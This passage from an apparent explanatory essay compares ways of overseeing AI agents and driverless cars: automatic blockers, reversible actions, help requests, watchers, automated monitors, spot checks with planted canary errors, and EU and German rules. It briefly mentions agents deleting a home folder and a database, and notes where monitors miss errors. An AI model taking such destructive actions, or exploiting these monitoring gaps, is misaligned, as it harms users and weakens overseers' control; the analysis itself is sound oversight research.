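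Otherwise, the protection has to be automatic. Foster recommends a small mechanism outside the model that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides. Engineers can check that mechanism thoroughly, but they can't check every plan the agent might produce. A coding agent's sandbox works this way, and automatic emergency braking does a similar job in a car. A spending limit that stops an agent only after it has overspent may be too late, so Foster wants mechanisms that predict what the agent's next action will cost and intervene first.

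These mechanisms depend on someone foreseeing the danger. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make this point in *Regulating AI Agents* about automatic kill switches, which need a trigger specified in advance. An agent in an unfamiliar situation can do damage without setting off any trigger.

### Slow or reversible harm

When harm is slow or easy to undo, a late reply to a help request or a review of the finished work is often good enough. If an agent orders the wrong ink cartridge, continuous monitoring would catch the error sooner, but it would take hours of attention to save at most a few dollars in postage.

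Designers can therefore improve oversight by making actions reversible. If a coding agent had only been able to move folders to a bin that kept them for 30 days, the owner of a deleted home folder would have had a month to notice. Foster proposes that services tell agents which actions are reversible, so that an agent in doubt can choose one of those and needs a stronger justification for anything permanent.

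Rollback works only if there is a clearly defined safe state to return to, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. Lemkin's database had an earlier version, but rollback can't undo an email that someone has already read. Harm that builds slowly can also continue for a long time if nobody checks for it.

### Many errors at once

Waymo's remote agents fell behind during the San Francisco blackout. Continuous monitors would have fallen behind too if each had watched 43 cars, Waymo's ratio of cars to remote agents, but a safety driver in every car would have coped. Whether either design keeps up with a surge depends on how many people are free for each system that needs one.

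Few companies will employ enough people to answer every request quickly at the busiest times, so whatever an agent does while it waits has to stay safe for much longer than a normal reply takes. A company can also decide in advance which requests to answer first. For example, a driverless car blocking an ambulance should get help before one stopped in an empty side street, even if its request arrived later.

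Errors with a shared cause can also be hard to recognise one at a time. After Waymo's software release in September 2025, some cars stopped for school buses and then drove on. A person in one of those cars might have seen only a single odd decision. Someone comparing reports from the whole fleet could have traced the pattern to the release and withdrawn it before more cars made the same mistake.

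### A wrong answer from a person

More time would have helped in Austin only if the remote agent had used it to look again. A person monitoring continuously can also misjudge a scene, or take over when the system is right.

A company needs a second source of evidence to catch a wrong answer, such as the car's own sensors or another person. The second person should answer separately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that people record their own view before they see an AI system's recommendation, because the recommendation tends to pull their judgement towards it. The same precaution makes sense when the first opinion comes from a colleague.

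### What a watcher adds to help requests

An invented example shows how much the two designs might achieve together. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. It flags 60% of them, the person answers 90% of those requests correctly, and 95% of the correct answers arrive in time:

100 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 51.3

Help requests catch about 51 of the 100 errors in time. Of the other 49, the agent never asks for help with 40, the person gives a wrong answer on six, and the right answer comes too late for three.

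A person who watches the same agent notices 50% of the errors and can act in time on 60% of those, so watching alone catches 30. If the watcher is just as good at catching the errors that help requests missed, the combination catches

51.3 + 48.7 × 0.30 = 65.9

or about 66. This assumes that the two designs miss errors independently. But an error that gives the agent no reason for doubt may look normal to a person too. If the watcher is only half as good on the errors that help requests missed, the total is

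51.3 + 48.7 × 0.15 = 58.6

or about 59. The watcher then prevents only seven more errors, for a full-time job.

The pessimistic figure may be closer to the truth. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, paid testers refused commands the classifier had missed only about a third as often as commands it had blocked. At that ratio, the watcher in the example would catch about five more errors. This is only a rough indication, because the test compared people with a classifier rather than with an agent's own help requests.

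A watcher who has seen the agent ask sensible questions all morning may also relax and assume that all is well when it is silent. The watcher would then catch fewer than 30 errors, and the total would fall further.

Other improvements could achieve more than adding a watcher. If the agent flagged 80% of its errors instead of 60%, help requests alone would catch 68 errors. Alternatively, a short delay before each risky action could give the watcher time to act on everything they notice. Watching alone would then catch 50 errors. The two methods together would catch about 76 if their misses were independent, and about 63 if the watcher were half as good at catching the errors that help requests missed.

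These totals count every error equally. A design that catches 66 minor mistakes but misses the deletion of a database could be worse than one that catches 50 errors including the deletion.

### Automated monitors that call a person

A separate monitor can send the help request that the agent didn't send. Suppose a monitor spots half of the 40 unflagged errors and holds each action until somebody answers, with the same 90% and 95% success rates. It adds

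40 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 17.1

which brings the total to about 68. That is more than the watcher achieved in either version of the example, and nobody has to watch. A monitor that spots only a fifth of the unflagged errors would add about seven, as many as the weaker watcher.

Whether people will tolerate such a monitor depends on how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI's automatic reviewer seldom interrupted anyone, but GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert almost every time, and users would probably soon ignore a monitor like that.

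The monitor may also miss the same errors as the agent. Zhu and Cai warn that using several agents together can lead to correlated failures, and two copies of the same model are especially likely to misread a request in the same way. Monitors built on different models, or simple programs that check one property, seem safer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automating checks that require no judgement so that people can concentrate on the rest. For example, a program can verify that a deletion stays inside the project folder, but it can't tell whether the user wanted the old branches on the shared server deleted.

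### Spot checks and planted errors

Random checks catch few errors directly. Suppose the 100 errors occur among 10,000 actions and a reviewer examines 500 actions at random. On average, the sample contains only two of the 40 unflagged errors. Even if the reviewer recognises both, the other 38 go undetected.

The checks are still useful because they show roughly how many errors the other safeguards miss. Two unflagged errors in 500 actions suggest about 40 in 10,000, but with only two errors to go on, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 145. Regular checks over several months would narrow that range, provided the agent didn't change in the meantime.

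A reviewer can overlook errors too. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's work. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, a reviewer who finds 12 of 20 probably misses about 40% of real errors. The company can give a reviewer who misses canaries a break, a different task or more training. It has to make sure that the planted errors can't do damage if the reviewer approves them.

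### Watching only the risky phases

Short watches avoid much of the vigilance decrement. In another invented example, an agent works for five hours, including 30 minutes on a live system, and makes 60% of its unflagged errors in those 30 minutes. A person who watches only those 30 minutes is still alert and notices 70% of the errors made then, or 42% of the total. A person who watches all five hours notices 50% of the total, which is slightly better but takes ten times as long.

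OpenAI's watch mode was a version of this approach. It fails when a dangerous step looks harmless, such as an agent cleaning up its temporary files, because few people would choose to watch it.

A person who joins partway through must also catch up on what the agent has done, much like a driver after a takeover request. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompting the person at such moments, for example by asking what assumption their approval rests on. The agent has to wait while the person answers.

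### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to do it

All of these designs depend on a person who can recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become worse at this the more they oversee agents. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argues that operators lose skill and awareness of what is going on as an automated system takes over more of the work. The system handles the routine cases that would have kept them in practice, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies it leaves to them.

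Mitchell and colleagues argue that people overseeing AI agents need to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. They argue that people who delegate work to agents get less practice at all three, that beginners may never learn these skills, and that both groups then approve work after less scrutiny. If a company treats those approvals as a sign of quality and trains its next model on them, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful oversight even harder.

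People clearly pay less attention when a machine does the work, but there is less evidence that they lose skill lastingly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged. But the essay writers weren't overseeing an agent, and developers' accounts from a single point in time can't show a decline. Mitchell and colleagues themselves present the training loop as a possibility.

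The best reply is that the effects are modest and that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which gives this some support because they may have learned where it goes wrong. But they may also have been different from other users from the start.

Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions and relies on people to authorise them as it goes. They add that agents change faster than people can adapt. The second point is good because habits learned on one model may be wrong for the next. The first shows that overseeing agents is difficult, but not that it makes people worse at it. The reply they are answering therefore casts real doubt on the claim of lasting damage. It is a much weaker defence of current oversight, which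 often fails even when people's skills are intact.

If skills do fade, they should fade differently under the two designs. A watcher gets little practice at anything except watching. People who answer help requests all day practise on hard cases, though only the kinds that the system flags. But the driver of a Level 3 car who gets one urgent request a year hardly practises at all.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work without AI and rotate between tasks. Employers could also check whether people spend less and less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their behavior to score well on the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company records reading time can leave the window open without reading.

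### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general rule on human oversight for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rule will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of the Annex III uses, for which the original date was 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

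As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can monitor its operation, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help those people stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system.

Most of these are things a watcher needs. Article 14 sets no response time and doesn't require a system to ask for help when it is unsure, though a provider could choose help requests as one of its oversight measures. It does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a stop button alone could hardly meet that requirement if the system can do serious harm in an instant.

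The article is stricter about wrong human answers when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 suits agents poorly because it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions, which is often unrealistic. Many agents may also fall outside the article, because being an agent doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. They also find the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems, too weak. A provider can specify oversight measures for a deployer to carry out, but in their reading the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry them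 out. It does oblige deployers to appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise.

### Germany's technical supervisors

Germany has a more specific law for driverless vehicles, in force since 28 July 2021. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021) explains that the law allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas if each has a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle or enable manoeuvres from outside. Like Waymo's remote agents, the supervisor doesn't steer. The German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* says that only the vehicle itself does.

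The bill that went to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, set out a help-request design in which a car had to operate without constant monitoring by its supervisor. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it had to put itself into a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. It had to signal in good time that it needed a decision, and stop by itself if it lost its radio connection. A Bundestag committee redefined the safe state as a standstill in the safest possible place. A car that waited for an answer in the middle of an intersection, as some did in San Francisco, would have trouble meeting that standard.

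The bill required a driver or, for autonomous functions, a technical supervisor on site to monitor test vehicles at all times. This monitoring covered the period when engineers were still discovering a car's errors. Once the car had a permit for regular use, the bill relied on help requests instead.

To deal with wrong human answers, the bill also required a car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specified, and to stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger somebody. This check would protect a cyclist in the car's path, but it might not have stopped the Waymo in Austin, since the lane past the bus may have been clear.

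The weak point of this arrangement is errors that the car doesn't report. The bill required cars to recognise their own limits, but a car that misjudges a situation may not detect that it has reached one. The supervisor's duties all began with a signal from the car or with the car entering the safe state, so in regular operation nobody had to look for unreported errors. According to the Library of Congress, the law requires a vehicle's registered keeper to store data including its speed, its position and any commands it received from outside, which investigators can use later to study accidents and near misses.
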